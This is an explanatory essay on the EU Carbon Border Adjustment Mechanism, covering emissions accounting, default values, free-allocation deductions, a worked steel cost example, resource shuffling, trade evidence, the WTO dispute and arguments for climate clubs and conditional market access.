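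The exemption excludes very little of the emissions from imports because a small proportion of importers account for the vast majority of them, according to data from the reporting phase cited in the amendment's preamble. Legislators set a target of covering 99% of emissions, added a margin of a quarter of a percentage point, and chose the weight limit that would achieve this. Each April the Commission must recalculate the limit using the latest import data, and change it if the result differs from the current limit by more than 15 tonnes.

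An importer that goes over 50 tonnes owes certificates for everything it imported that year, including the first 50 tonnes. At 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, certificates for those 50 tonnes would cost about €8,200 at the latest price, before any deductions. This gives importers a reason to split their imports among several companies. If a split has no genuine commercial purpose, the regulation requires authorities to disregard it and treat it as a serious infringement.

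### Measuring emissions at the plant

The regulation calls the emissions that count for a product its embedded emissions. The starting point is the plant where the product was made, which the regulation calls an installation. Its operator works out which of the plant's emissions come from making that product and divides them by the output:

Embedded emissions per tonne = (emissions from making the product + emissions embedded in the materials used) ÷ tonnes produced

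The second term matters for a plant that buys half-finished goods. A rolling mill, for example, emits fairly little when it heats thick slabs of steel and presses them into coil. Suppose it emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of coil and uses a tonne of slab whose production emitted 1.9 tonnes. Each tonne of coil then has embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes, and the importer pays for all of them. Without this rule, a company could avoid most of the charge by making slab in one plant and rolling it in another. The operator leaves out materials from the EU or an exempt country, because their makers are already subject to the EU's carbon price or an equivalent one.

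An independent verifier, accredited by a national body in the EU, then has to establish with "reasonable assurance" that the figures contain no material errors. This normally requires a visit to the plant. According to the National Law Review, an American legal publication, the rules require a visit in the first year and at least one every two years after that. The importer has to keep its records for four years after the year of the declaration, and the Commission can reopen the declaration during that time.

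A foreign operator can register its plant with the Commission, have its emissions verified and share the result with any number of importers, so one inspection can cover all of its European customers. But registration is voluntary, as is every other step the regulation sets out for foreign producers.

Because emissions are measured separately for each plant, a producer with several plants can send its cleanest existing output to the EU and the rest elsewhere without reducing its emissions. This practice is called resource shuffling.

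### Default values

When a producer provides no verified data, the importer uses a default value. The Commission sets one for each product and exporting country, equal to the country's average emissions per tonne plus a mark-up. If it has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten countries with the highest emissions for that product among exporters with reliable data. A country that publishes no reliable data therefore gets a higher default than most countries that do.

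GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?*, a guide from an Indian consultancy, gives the mark-up on default emissions values for steel as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The default for Indian hot-rolled steel is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 4.71 with the 2026 mark-up. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (2025) gave a default of 3.167 tonnes for Chinese slab before the mark-up. It estimated that this would cost the importer about €144 per tonne of slab.

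The mark-up exists because a default set at the national average would benefit producers with above-average emissions. Without the mark-up, clean mills would report their actual emissions, dirty mills would use the average, and the EU would undercount the total. Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension* explains that the mark-up allows for plants whose emissions exceed the average, and that the Commission is introducing it gradually to avoid a sudden effect on prices.

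Leaving aside the cost of verification, an Indian mill that emits 4.0 tonnes saves its customers money by reporting its emissions in 2026, because the default is 4.71. A mill that emits 5.0 tonnes does better not to report. In 2027 the mark-up raises the default to 5.14, so the second mill also gains by reporting. From 2028 the default is 5.56, and only mills that emit more than that still gain by not reporting. The mark-up can't get the highest-emitting plants to report unless it is set very high.

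This makes the EU much less dependent on foreign cooperation. It can't inspect a mill that refuses entry, but it can assume that the mill is dirty and charge its customers accordingly, so a clean mill has to prove that its emissions are lower. The approach depends on good estimates of what producers in each country typically emit. According to the legal texts collected by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, the Commission had to correct its first tables because some values were missing and others had rounding problems, and the defaults and mark-ups are due for revision by December 2027. Importers can also argue for a lower default for a particular region if they have reliable data.

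### The deduction for free allocation

European producers of these goods will still receive some free allowances until 2034. If importers had to pay for all of their emissions in the meantime, European producers would enjoy the old protection and the new one at once. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) therefore gives importers a matching deduction, so that European goods never get better treatment than imports:

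Deduction per tonne = share still given free × correction factor × benchmark

The benchmark is a standard amount of emissions per tonne of product, which the EU bases largely on its most efficient plants. The correction factor reduces free allocation across all industries if their combined entitlement exceeds the number of free allowances available. The share still given free falls each year. GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* gives these figures:

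| Year of import | Share of the benchmark deducted |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% |
| 2030 | 51.5% |
| 2033 | 14% |
| 2034 onwards | 0% |

Most of the change comes late in the schedule. The directive on the emissions trading system, not the CBAM regulation, sets the percentages, so legislators could change them by amending the directive. The Commission proposed a revision of the trading system in July 2026, so the figures for later years are less certain than those for 2026 and 2027.

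The 97.5% applies to the benchmark, so importers pay for 2.5% of their emissions in 2026 only if the foreign plant emits exactly as much as the benchmark. For hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace, the benchmark is 1.370 tonnes, so the deduction is about 1.34 tonnes if the correction factor is 1. If a mill emits 2.0 tonnes, the importer gets the same deduction and pays for the remaining 0.66 tonnes or so, a third of the mill's emissions.

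The benchmark also depends on the method of production. For the same kind of coil, it is 0.481 tonnes if the steel comes from iron made with natural gas and 0.072 tonnes if it comes from scrap melted in an electric furnace. The gas route needed its own figure because the EU's trading system gives it the same benchmark as blast furnaces, which is higher. The Commission found that under that shared benchmark, importers of gas-based steel would have owed nothing for the first few years, while importers of scrap-based steel, which is cleaner, would have had to pay.

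These separate benchmarks weaken the incentive to switch to a cleaner method while free allocation lasts. Suppose a scrap-based mill emits 0.3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil. In 2026 its customers need about 0.23 certificates per tonne, compared with 0.66 for the blast-furnace mill that emits 2.0. The mills' emissions differ by 1.7 tonnes, but the charge differs by only 0.43 certificates. By 2034 the deduction is gone, and the charge differs by the full 1.7 certificates.

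### Credit for carbon prices paid abroad

A foreign steel mill may already pay for carbon at home. If the importer also had to pay the full EU charge, the carbon cost would be higher for foreign steel than for European steel. In a December 2025 report, the European Commission counted about 80 carbon pricing instruments in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

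According to SteelOrbis, a steel industry news site, the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/2498 lets an importer deduct a carbon tax or the cost of allowances if the foreign scheme is compulsory and applies to exports as well as domestic sales. The list of recognised schemes includes those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

The importer can deduct only the carbon price that the producer actually paid, after subtracting free allowances, refunds and other compensation. Suppose a mill emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel in a country where an allowance to emit one tonne costs €10. For each tonne of steel, the government gives the mill 1.8 free allowances, so the mill buys only 0.2 and pays €2. The importer can then deduct €2 per tonne of steel, not €20. A government therefore can't protect its exporters from the charge by announcing a high carbon price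 and handing most of the money back.

An independent certifier has to confirm the payment. From 2027 the Commission can also publish a default carbon price for a country, which saves importers from collecting proof. Importers who use default values for emissions may use only this default price. Producers can count some international carbon credits towards what they paid, up to 10% of the emissions they report under the foreign scheme.

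The credit lets foreign governments collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. If India charges its steelmakers another €10 per tonne of carbon emitted in making steel for Europe, European importers owe the EU €10 less per tonne, and India gets the revenue.

The EU gives credit only for carbon prices. If a government bans coal-fired furnaces or requires mills to capture their carbon, the importer cannot deduct what the mills spent to comply. But the mills' measured emissions should fall, and the importer then needs fewer certificates. The foreign rule can therefore lower the charge without the EU having to judge whether it is equivalent to the EU's own.

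A country can avoid the charge entirely by joining the EU's trading system or fully linking its own system to it, provided its producers pay the carbon price with no larger rebates than the EU allows. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt on this basis. From January 2027, Norway and Iceland will also apply the charge to their imports from other countries.

A neighbouring country can apply for an exemption for electricity if its power market is so closely integrated with the EU's that a border charge would not be workable. It has to adopt EU electricity and environmental rules, commit to climate neutrality by 2050 and, by 2030, introduce emissions trading for electricity at a price equivalent to the EU's. It can lose the exemption if it supports new power stations with high emissions. No country was listed for this exemption in the version of the regulation that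 took effect in October 2025.

### Buying and surrendering certificates

The EU introduced the charge in stages. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report their emissions, which gave them time to learn the method and gave the Commission data for its default values. The steps that follow for imports in 2026 are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Emissions in imported goods begin to count |
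| 1 February 2027 | Member states begin to sell certificates |
| 30 September 2027 | Importers declare their 2026 emissions and surrender certificates for them |
| 31 October 2027 | Last day to ask for a refund on spare certificates |
| 1 November 2027 | The Commission cancels unused certificates for 2026 without compensation |

The price of a certificate for goods imported in 2026 is the average auction price of EU allowances in the quarter when the goods arrived. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) gives €75.36 for the first quarter, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third. The Commission will publish the fourth-quarter price on 4 January 2027. It will then publish a price each week, based on the previous week's average.

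Certificates differ from allowances in three ways. Importers can't build up a stock for later years, because the Commission cancels old certificates. They can sell spare certificates only back to the government, at the price they paid and within limits. The EU also doesn't cap the number of certificates it sells, so imports can grow as long as someone pays for their emissions.

From 2027, importers must hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions in the goods they have imported since January, after the deduction for free allocation. This reduces the risk that a company will import for a year and then go out of business before buying its certificates.

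An importer that fails to surrender enough certificates must pay a penalty and still surrender the missing ones. Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a law firm briefing, puts the penalty at €100 per tonne, rising with consumer prices. Someone who imports without authorisation and exceeds the 50-tonne limit normally pays three to five times as much, although the authorities can reduce this if the excess is small. A declarant that repeatedly fails to hold or surrender enough certificates can lose its authorisation, and customs officers must then refuse its goods, however low their emissions. The EU therefore excludes only importers who break the scheme's rules.

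### One shipment of steel

All of these steps combine into one calculation:

Certificates owed = tonnes imported × (embedded emissions per tonne − free-allocation deduction per tonne) − credit for carbon prices paid abroad

The credit is the amount paid abroad divided by the average certificate price for the year. The cost is the number of certificates owed multiplied by their price.

Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil from a hypothetical Indian mill with blast furnaces, which emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coil and pays no carbon price at home. The calculation uses the benchmark of 1.370, a correction factor of 1 and the certificate price for the third quarter of 2026, €82.32. It uses the same certificate price and average Indian emissions for 2034 to isolate the effect of the rules, although both will probably change.

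| For 1,000 tonnes of coil | 2026, verified data | 2026, default value | 2034, verified data | 2034, default value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted (tonnes) | 2,000 | 4,708 | 2,000 | 5,564 |
| Deduction for free allocation | 1,336 | 1,336 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificates owed | 664 | 3,372 | 2,000 | 5,564 |
| Total cost | €54,700 | €277,600 | €164,600 | €458,000 |
| Cost per tonne of coil | €55 | €278 | €165 | €458 |

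With verified data, the charge triples between 2026 and 2034 even though the steel and the carbon price stay the same. As a European mill with the same emissions lost its free allowances, its carbon cost would rise in much the same way. If coil sells for about €600 a tonne before carbon costs, the charge rises from 9% to 27% of that price.

In 2026 the importer pays €55 a tonne with a verified report and at least €278 without one, so the missing data add more to the bill than the emissions themselves. The €278 could be higher, because the example uses the most generous benchmark for this kind of coil, and the deduction would be smaller if the Commission's default for India assumes another production method. For a mill that sells thousands of tonnes to Europe, a site visit and paperwork should cost far less than the difference between the two charges.

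A carbon price in India would reduce the number of certificates the importer has to surrender for 2034. If the mill actually paid €10 for each of the 2,000 tonnes, the importer could deduct €20,000. At €82.32 per certificate, that is a credit of 243 certificates, which leaves 1,757 to surrender. The total carbon cost of the steel would still be €164,600, but India would collect €20,000 of it.

An unauthorised importer would pay much more. The authorities calculate the number of missing certificates from default values, which for this shipment in 2026 would give at least 3,372. The penalty would be three to five times €100 for each certificate, or between €1 million and €1.7 million, on steel worth about €600,000.

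The mill has the same reason to reduce its emissions in both years, because the deduction does not shrink when the mill gets cleaner. If the mill cuts emissions from 2.0 to 1.5 tonnes per tonne of coil, the importer needs 500 fewer certificates and saves about €41,000. However, this money goes to the importer first. The mill benefits only if it can charge more for the cleaner steel or sell more of it, and it gains nothing on steel it sells outside Europe.

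## What the border charge misses and what it has changed so far

Importers pay only for carbon dioxide emitted in making listed goods that enter the EU. Foreign producers can therefore reduce the bill without reducing their emissions, and some leakage involves no imports into the EU. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a revision of the CBAM that addresses some of these gaps. Both institutions still have to adopt it formally, and the legal text will appear only after technical work is finished.

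### Goods made from covered materials

The charge makes steel more expensive in Europe, which hurts European factories that turn steel into other products. At the invented prices from the earlier example, a European factory that makes steel shelves pays €760 for a tonne of European steel once free allowances are gone. A competitor outside the EU pays €600 and can ship finished shelves to Europe without a carbon charge, because shelves are not on the list. If the European factory loses customers, the mill that supplies it loses sales too, and emissions leak one step further down the supply chain. Free allowances avoided this problem by keeping down the price of European steel for the factories that use it.

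The December agreement would extend the charge to 417 product codes from January 2028. The European Commission had proposed about 180 in December 2025. According to Mondaq (2026), the member states raised this to about 200 in June, and the Parliament asked for 457 in September. The agreed number is much closer to the Parliament's.

SteelOrbis lists three criteria for choosing the products to add to the charge. Carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's total cost, imports must make up at least 10% of its EU market, and making it must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. With a carbon cost of €160 per tonne of steel, a product meets the 5% test only if it costs no more than €3,200 for each tonne of steel it contains. Simple shelves would pass, but a precision machine with the same amount of steel would not. The selected goods are on average almost 80% steel and aluminium. Adding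 them would raise the annual value of imports under the charge from €111 billion to €265 billion. Value is a poor guide to emissions, though, because a finished product is worth more than the metal in it.

Online sellers can avoid the charge by splitting a large delivery into many small ones. From July 2028, they would have to surrender certificates for all covered goods they sell to EU customers at a distance, whatever the value.

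The agreement also creates a new gap, because the Commission could temporarily exempt goods from the charge if serious and unforeseen circumstances severely harm the EU market, or if prices stay high. Infobae's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026) reports that the Parliament had rejected such exemptions and wanted to spend revenue from the charge on the affected industries instead. In the negotiations, the member states had proposed a high bar, a price rise of more than 50% lasting at least six months. A company deciding whether to build a cleaner plant for the European market now has to consider that the EU might suspend the charge when steel is most expensive.

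### Resource shuffling

A foreign producer with several plants can lower the charge by changing which plant supplies Europe. Suppose a firm has two steel plants that each make a million tonnes a year. The clean plant emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the dirty one emits 2.5. The firm sells 400,000 tonnes a year to the EU. At first, half of this comes from each plant. Later, all of it comes from the clean plant, and the firm sells all the dirty plant's steel to its other customers. The table uses the certificate price for the third quarter of 2026, €82.32, and leaves out the deduction for free allocation, as will be the case in 2034.

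| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steel sent to the EU from the clean plant | 200,000 tonnes | 400,000 tonnes |
| Steel sent to the EU from the dirty plant | 200,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions the EU charges for | 600,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |
| Cost of certificates | €49.4 million | €16.5 million |
| The firm's total emissions | 3 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |

The emissions embedded in Europe's imports fall by two-thirds, but global emissions do not fall. Any firm that can choose which of its products, or AI models, to sell in a strict market could similarly sell the cleaner or safer ones there and the rest elsewhere.

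Shuffling can also bring back the leakage the charge is meant to prevent. Suppose European buyers switch another 100,000 tonnes of orders from a European mill to the firm's clean plant. The dirty plant has idle capacity, so it makes 100,000 tonnes more for the customers the clean plant stops supplying. The firm's emissions rise by 250,000 tonnes, but the EU charges for only 50,000. If the European mill emitted 2.0 tonnes per tonne of steel, its emissions fall by 200,000 tonnes, and the leakage rate on this batch is 125%.

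The firm can do this only while it has clean steel to spare. If Europe wanted more than a million tonnes, the firm would have to send some from the dirty plant or invest in cleaner production. Shuffling is therefore easiest for a country that sells Europe a small part of its output and already has some clean plants.

India seems to be such a country. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank in Brussels, found that for most of the steel exports it examined, India has plants clean enough to gain from the charge. At national average emissions, the charge on Indian exports would come to €762 million in 2034. Sandbag expects exporters to adjust, partly by redirecting cleaner output to Europe, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the modelled fees then drop to €407 million. After also counting the higher prices that exporters could get in Europe, Sandbag puts the net cost at €79 million. Some of the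 drop comes from Sandbag replacing national averages with figures for particular products and methods, rather than from shuffling. But a large part of India's expected bill could disappear without any Indian plant emitting less.

Producers can also shuffle metal made from scrap. Melting scrap emits much less than making new metal, so a producer can send recycled metal to Europe and sell new metal everywhere else. Because good scrap is scarce, this does not change how much scrap the world recycles. The Commission and the member states wanted to count the emissions from originally making the metal in factory offcuts, so that a producer could not remelt the offcuts and sell the result as almost carbon-free. For aluminium, the Parliament also wanted to count these emissions for old scrap, such as used cans.

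The December agreement has rules against "harmful" resource shuffling, which the member states and the Parliament had initially defined differently. According to Mondaq, the member states' definition covered a producer that controls several sites, deliberately sends its cleanest output to the EU, has no serious plan to clean up the rest and faces no carbon price comparable to the EU's. For goods and countries with a high risk of shuffling, their version would have required the importer to show that none had occurred. The Parliament's definition covered any redirection of existing clean goods to Europe that neither created new low-carbon capacity nor lowered the producer's emissions. Its version would have required importers of high-risk goods to use the country's default value from the outset.

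The Parliament's approach would stop the firm in the example from gaining, because steel from either plant would bear the same charge. But a firm that had just invested heavily in a clean plant would also lose its advantage until the Commission reviewed the case. The member states' approach keeps that advantage but depends on judging a company's intentions and plans. That approach also misses shuffling between companies. If a European buyer replaces a dirty Indian supplier with a clean one, and the dirty supplier finds another customer, total emissions may stay the same even though neither supplier has several sites to shuffle between.

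### Markets the charge does not reach

The CBAM has no export rebate, so a European steelmaker that sells to Egypt, for example, pays the full European carbon price on that steel, while a rival from a country without carbon pricing pays nothing. *Greening at the border* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026) warns that this disadvantage may grow as free allowances disappear and the European carbon price rises. In Misch and Wingender's figures for the United States, more than four-fifths of the leakage came from lost exports rather than extra imports. If Europe is similar, a charge on imports addresses the smaller part of the leakage.

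An export rebate would refund the carbon cost of steel that leaves the EU, but it might count as an export subsidy under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The Commission has instead proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund. According to the accounting firm EY, it would support EU producers that still face a risk of leakage on goods made in 2026 and 2027. Talwaria's *EU Strengthens CBAM Rules* gives the fund's estimated size as €600 million. Istituto Bruno Leoni's *The EU Fights Carbon and Loses*, an opinion piece from an Italian free-market think tank, compares this with an estimated cost of about €1.4 billion and argues that the fund probably breaks WTO rules too. Even if the fund survives a challenge, it covers only two years of production, so steelmakers still won't know whether exporting from Europe will be profitable in 2034, when the last free allowances for steel are gone.

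The border charge also misses leakage through fuel prices. When lower European demand makes coal and gas cheaper, people elsewhere may burn more to heat homes or generate electricity, and Europe can't charge for those emissions at its border. More countries would need to cap their own emissions to limit this leakage.

The border charge misses most production outside the EU because most of it is never sold there. A mill that sends 5% of its steel to the EU has a reason to cut the emissions from that 5%, or to fill those orders with steel that is already clean, but it may do neither. The Centre for European Reform's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase*, a policy brief written about a year into the reporting phase, points out that a producer with small sales to the EU can absorb the charge by spreading it across all its output.

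The EU addresses this mainly by crediting carbon prices paid abroad. A foreign scheme qualifies only if it covers domestic sales as well as exports, so a government that introduces one to help its exporters also puts a carbon price on steel sold at home. The CBAM's reach therefore depends heavily on what other governments do.

### How trade has changed

The average cost to trade is very small. Dolphin and Ferrucci used 2021 data on trade and on the carbon intensity of each sector to estimate the full charge as if it were a tariff. It adds about 0.1% to the value of EU imports, ranging from 0.025% in Austria to 0.35% in Croatia. For exporting countries, it averages about 0.04% of the value of their exports to the EU and reaches 1.2% for the most affected country. They assumed that nobody changes what they buy, sell or produce, and describe these figures as upper bounds on the direct cost at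 current scope and prices.

These averages include trade that the charge does not apply to, such as wine and software. The cost is much higher for the few products it covers. Mongabay-India (2026) cites an estimate by the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian research group, that many Indian exporters may have to cut their prices by 15% to 22% to stay competitive.

The Centre for European Reform found no discernible change in EU imports of the covered goods in the first year of reporting, and attributed the large shifts of recent years to Russia's war on Ukraine and Britain's departure from the EU. But importers were not yet paying the charge, and country totals can miss changes between firms, where researchers have found some effect.

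*Early signs the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU-India steel* (Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues, 2025) compares how dirtier and cleaner Indian steel firms responded during the reporting phase, using each firm's export records and outside estimates of its emissions and production. The dirtier firms reduced the size of their shipments to the EU and got lower prices. The cleaner firms shipped about as much as before and may have got higher prices. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2025), where two of the researchers work, describes this as a sign that the CBAM is "already working as intended".

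That is true only of the trade pattern. The study followed shipments to the EU, and the published summaries do not report where the dirtier steel went, so the export figures cannot show whether emissions fell. Emissions fell if the dirtier firms produced less and nobody else made up the difference, but those firms' emissions did not fall if they sold the steel in India or Vietnam instead.

Aytun, Berg and colleagues studied Turkish exporters using firm-level data from 2019 to 2023, when the EU announced the charge but collected nothing. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in firms more and less exposed to the charge. They found that the more exposed firms exported less to the EU and more to other countries. These firms also invested more, especially in machinery and equipment. New machinery can lower emissions, but it can also help a firm make different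 products for different customers, so the investment alone doesn't show that the firms became cleaner.

The Indian and Turkish results predate January 2026, when imports began to incur the charge. They show that some firms respond to the prospect of paying, and the response may well grow when importers have to buy certificates. But some firms may also have reduced their EU sales temporarily while they learned to measure and report their emissions.

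### What has happened to emissions

None of these studies measured a fall in emissions. For that, the best available evidence is from models.

*The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) simulates trade among 32 countries and the rest of the world, in 44 sectors that buy materials from one another. Its main scenario extends the charge to every sector in the EU's emissions trading system, well beyond those it covers now. In that scenario, emissions embedded in the EU's direct imports fall by 8.84%. When emissions further up the supply chain are included, the fall is only 5.19%, because importers buy more of the goods the charge doesn't cover, and making those goods also takes carbon-intensive materials.

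Even if the charge covered far more goods than it does today, emissions outside the EU would fall by just 0.11%. That is much smaller than the effect on Europe's imports, partly because the EU buys only a small share of what other countries produce.

Even the 0.11% may be optimistic. The model represents each sector in each country with a single typical firm, so it cannot show a producer shuffling output between clean and dirty plants in the same country. Shuffling would make the emissions embedded in imports fall further than the model predicts, and global emissions fall less. But the model also leaves out governments introducing a carbon price in response to the charge, which could reduce emissions by a lot more.

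The CBAM's main purpose is to stop emissions from rising abroad when European industry loses its free allowances, so a small fall in foreign emissions does not mean it has failed. Judging its success would require comparing a Europe with the border charge and no free allowances to a Europe with neither, and the EU has only just begun to withdraw the allowances. The Centre for European Reform cites the Commission's own modelling, in which the charge substantially reduces leakage, most of all for fertiliser.

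### New carbon prices abroad

The credit gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. The Centre for European Reform reported that Turkey and Brazil were considering carbon pricing to keep the revenue at home and reduce what their exporters would owe. Turkey's scheme is now on the EU's list of recognised schemes.

The CBAM did not cause all the schemes on that list. South Korea's trading system and China's regional pilots were running before the Commission proposed the charge in 2021, and Britain's system largely copies the one it left with Brexit. The case that the CBAM was a cause is stronger for Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU and has a clear financial motive. But Turkey's government had other reasons to act, including its own climate target, and no one can observe what it would have done without the charge. The CBAM probably led some schemes to start earlier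 and made others stricter, but the evidence is mostly timing and stated motives.

A new carbon price also has to be high enough to matter. A government can satisfy the EU's rules with a price of a few euros. Steel sold to Europe then bears the full European carbon price, while steel sold elsewhere bears only the low one.

### Objections to the charge

India considers the CBAM a unilateral trade barrier and, according to Business Today (2026), has called it discriminatory and protectionist. China has also called it protectionist. Some critics in the United States object that the EU gives credit for a carbon price but not for other climate policies, which can cost companies just as much.

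The EU replies that the charge applies to all imports regardless of origin, matches what European producers pay, and is being phased in slowly to give trade time to adjust. It can partly answer the American objection by pointing out that rules which cut a plant's emissions also lower its charge. But a mill that spent millions complying with such rules still faces the same charge as one that reached the same emissions without them.

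Poorer countries object to this equal treatment. The United Nations climate convention recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries should do more about climate change because they caused most of it and can afford more. The CBAM charges a steelmaker in Zimbabwe the same price per tonne of carbon as one in Japan. Producers in poorer countries tend to emit more carbon, so they pay more per tonne of steel, and they often have less money for cleaner equipment. According to the Centre for European Reform, Zimbabwe sends over 80% of its exports of covered goods to the EU, which makes it the most exposed country on a World Bank index despite its small trade volume.

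The obvious remedies are to exempt the poorest countries or give them money. The Centre for European Reform recommends considering at least a temporary exemption for the least developed countries and spending some of the revenue on cleaner industry in developing countries. An exemption would cost the EU little now, since these countries supply a small share of its imports. But companies could build new mills there to avoid the charge, so the exemption would need an end date or a limit on volume. In its position for the December negotiations, the Parliament proposed simpler reporting for the least developed countries and technical help for developing countries, but no exemption from payment.

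The fairness objection seems to me harder to answer than the accusation of protectionism. Equal carbon prices are a reasonable way to prevent leakage, but they do not determine who should pay for the transition. The EU could return the revenue to poorer exporters without weakening their incentive to cut emissions.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

Russia has brought the first formal WTO case against the CBAM. S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) reports that Russia asked the EU for consultations in May 2025, calling the measures "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory". The EU refused to consult with a country waging war on Ukraine, and in July 2026 it blocked Russia's first request for a panel to judge the case. A WTO member can block a panel only once, and Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade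 dispute in WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO agreed to set up the panel on 25 September. India, China, the United States and 15 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, which lets them present their views without joining Russia's side.

Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that a WTO member must treat the same product equally whichever member it comes from, and must not treat imports worse than domestic goods. The EU charges different amounts for identical steel coils if their makers emitted different amounts of carbon. Walczak and colleagues regard this as incompatible with equal treatment of trading partners. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* concludes that the mechanism is compatible with WTO law overall but does too little for poorer countries.

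Russia also challenges the default values, according to *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Charges based on them look harder to defend than charges based on verified emissions. Two mills with the same emissions and no verified data can face different charges solely because they are in different countries, although either can avoid this by having its emissions verified.

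Russia also argues that the EU's free allowances are an illegal export subsidy, because the EU decides which industries are at risk of leakage partly from how much they export. If the panel agreed, the EU would face legal trouble over the allowances it is phasing out as well as the border charge that replaces them.

In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU maintains that the CBAM is an environmental policy designed to comply with WTO rules. It also argues that Russia cannot expect to rely on those rules for better access to the EU market while the war continues, so part of the case may depend on the war rather than on carbon. The panel has not yet ruled. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so the losing side could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

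## Arguments for making market access conditional

The CBAM lets any steel into Europe as long as someone pays for its emissions, and it has little effect on steel that foreign mills sell elsewhere. Some economists argue that governments with large markets could do more by making access depend on what a foreign government or firm does. This matters for AI because a government can't give orders to a developer abroad, but it can decide what that developer may sell to its citizens.

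### Adjustment, penalty and exclusion

Discussions of trade and climate often conflate three instruments: adjustments, penalties and exclusions. An adjustment charges importers what domestic producers already pay, so that neither side gains from the difference in rules. A penalty makes trade more expensive for a country until its government adopts a policy. An exclusion bars goods that fail a standard, no matter how much the seller is willing to pay.

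Under an adjustment, if making a tonne of Indian steel emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importer pays for 2.0 tonnes. Under a penalty, everything India exports, including cotton shirts, might face a 3% tariff until India has a high enough carbon price. Under an exclusion, steel could not enter if making it emitted more than, say, 1.5 tonnes per tonne. Steel from a very clean Indian mill would incur a small charge under the adjustment and be allowed in under the exclusion, but under the penalty it would face the same tariff as any other Indian export.

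An adjustment requires a good estimate of the emissions from making each product, but it can work even if no foreign government changes its policy. A penalty can be much cruder. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that its purpose is to coerce, so it has to be credible and severe enough to change a government's decision. An exclusion requires a test that inspectors can apply and a market that sellers want to keep.

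One measure can serve two of these purposes. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The ban is an exclusion in form, but it served mainly as a penalty for not joining. A measure's purpose affects how to judge its result. An adjustment may have prevented leakage even if no other country changed its policies, but a penalty has failed if every outsider accepts it rather than joining.

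### Why an adjustment leaves most emissions alone

Every country benefits when others cut emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so each is tempted to free-ride. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, shows how little a self-interested government would do. In his simplest model, climate damage is proportional to a country's output, and

Carbon price a country chooses alone = its share of world output × social cost of carbon

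The social cost of carbon is the harm that one more tonne of emissions does worldwide. If it is $25, a country with 10% of world output sets a price of $2.50, because the other $22.50 of harm falls on other countries. Across the world, carbon prices would average about 12% of the efficient level.

Voluntary climate agreements do little to reduce emissions. As a coalition grows, its members agree on a higher carbon price to reflect the harm to all of them, and each has more to gain by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts. In models with identical countries, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

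In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimated how much border taxes could reduce carbon emissions, using a model of trade in 18 industries among 19 countries and regions. When each government sets the carbon tax that is best for its own citizens, world emissions fall by 5.4%. When each also sets the border taxes that are best for them, emissions fall by 6.6%. The best worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41%, so adding border taxes closes only 3.4% of the gap between national carbon taxes and a worldwide one.

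Farrokhi and Lashkaripour identify three weaknesses of border taxes. In their model, the tax depends on the average emissions of a country's whole industry, so no single firm can lower its tax by cutting its own emissions. Border taxes also miss goods that never cross a border, and industries that trade relatively little cause over 80% of the emissions from production. Finally, border taxes can't stop leakage through fuel prices. The CBAM partly avoids the first problem by letting producers report their own emissions, but it has the other two.

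### The argument for a condition

The argument for going beyond an adjustment has five premises:

- The market is large enough to matter to foreign firms or governments.
- Access to it is worth more to them than compliance costs.
- Someone can check whether they comply.
- They can't cheaply serve the market separately and carry on as before elsewhere.
- They believe that they will lose access, or pay for it, if they don't comply.

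### What access is worth

Nordhaus proposes a climate club, a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members. Each member can reach the minimum price with a tax or a trading system. The tariff does not depend on the carbon content of the goods, because a non-member harms others through all of its emissions, not only those from exports. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a duty based on carbon content would hardly affect its coal power stations.

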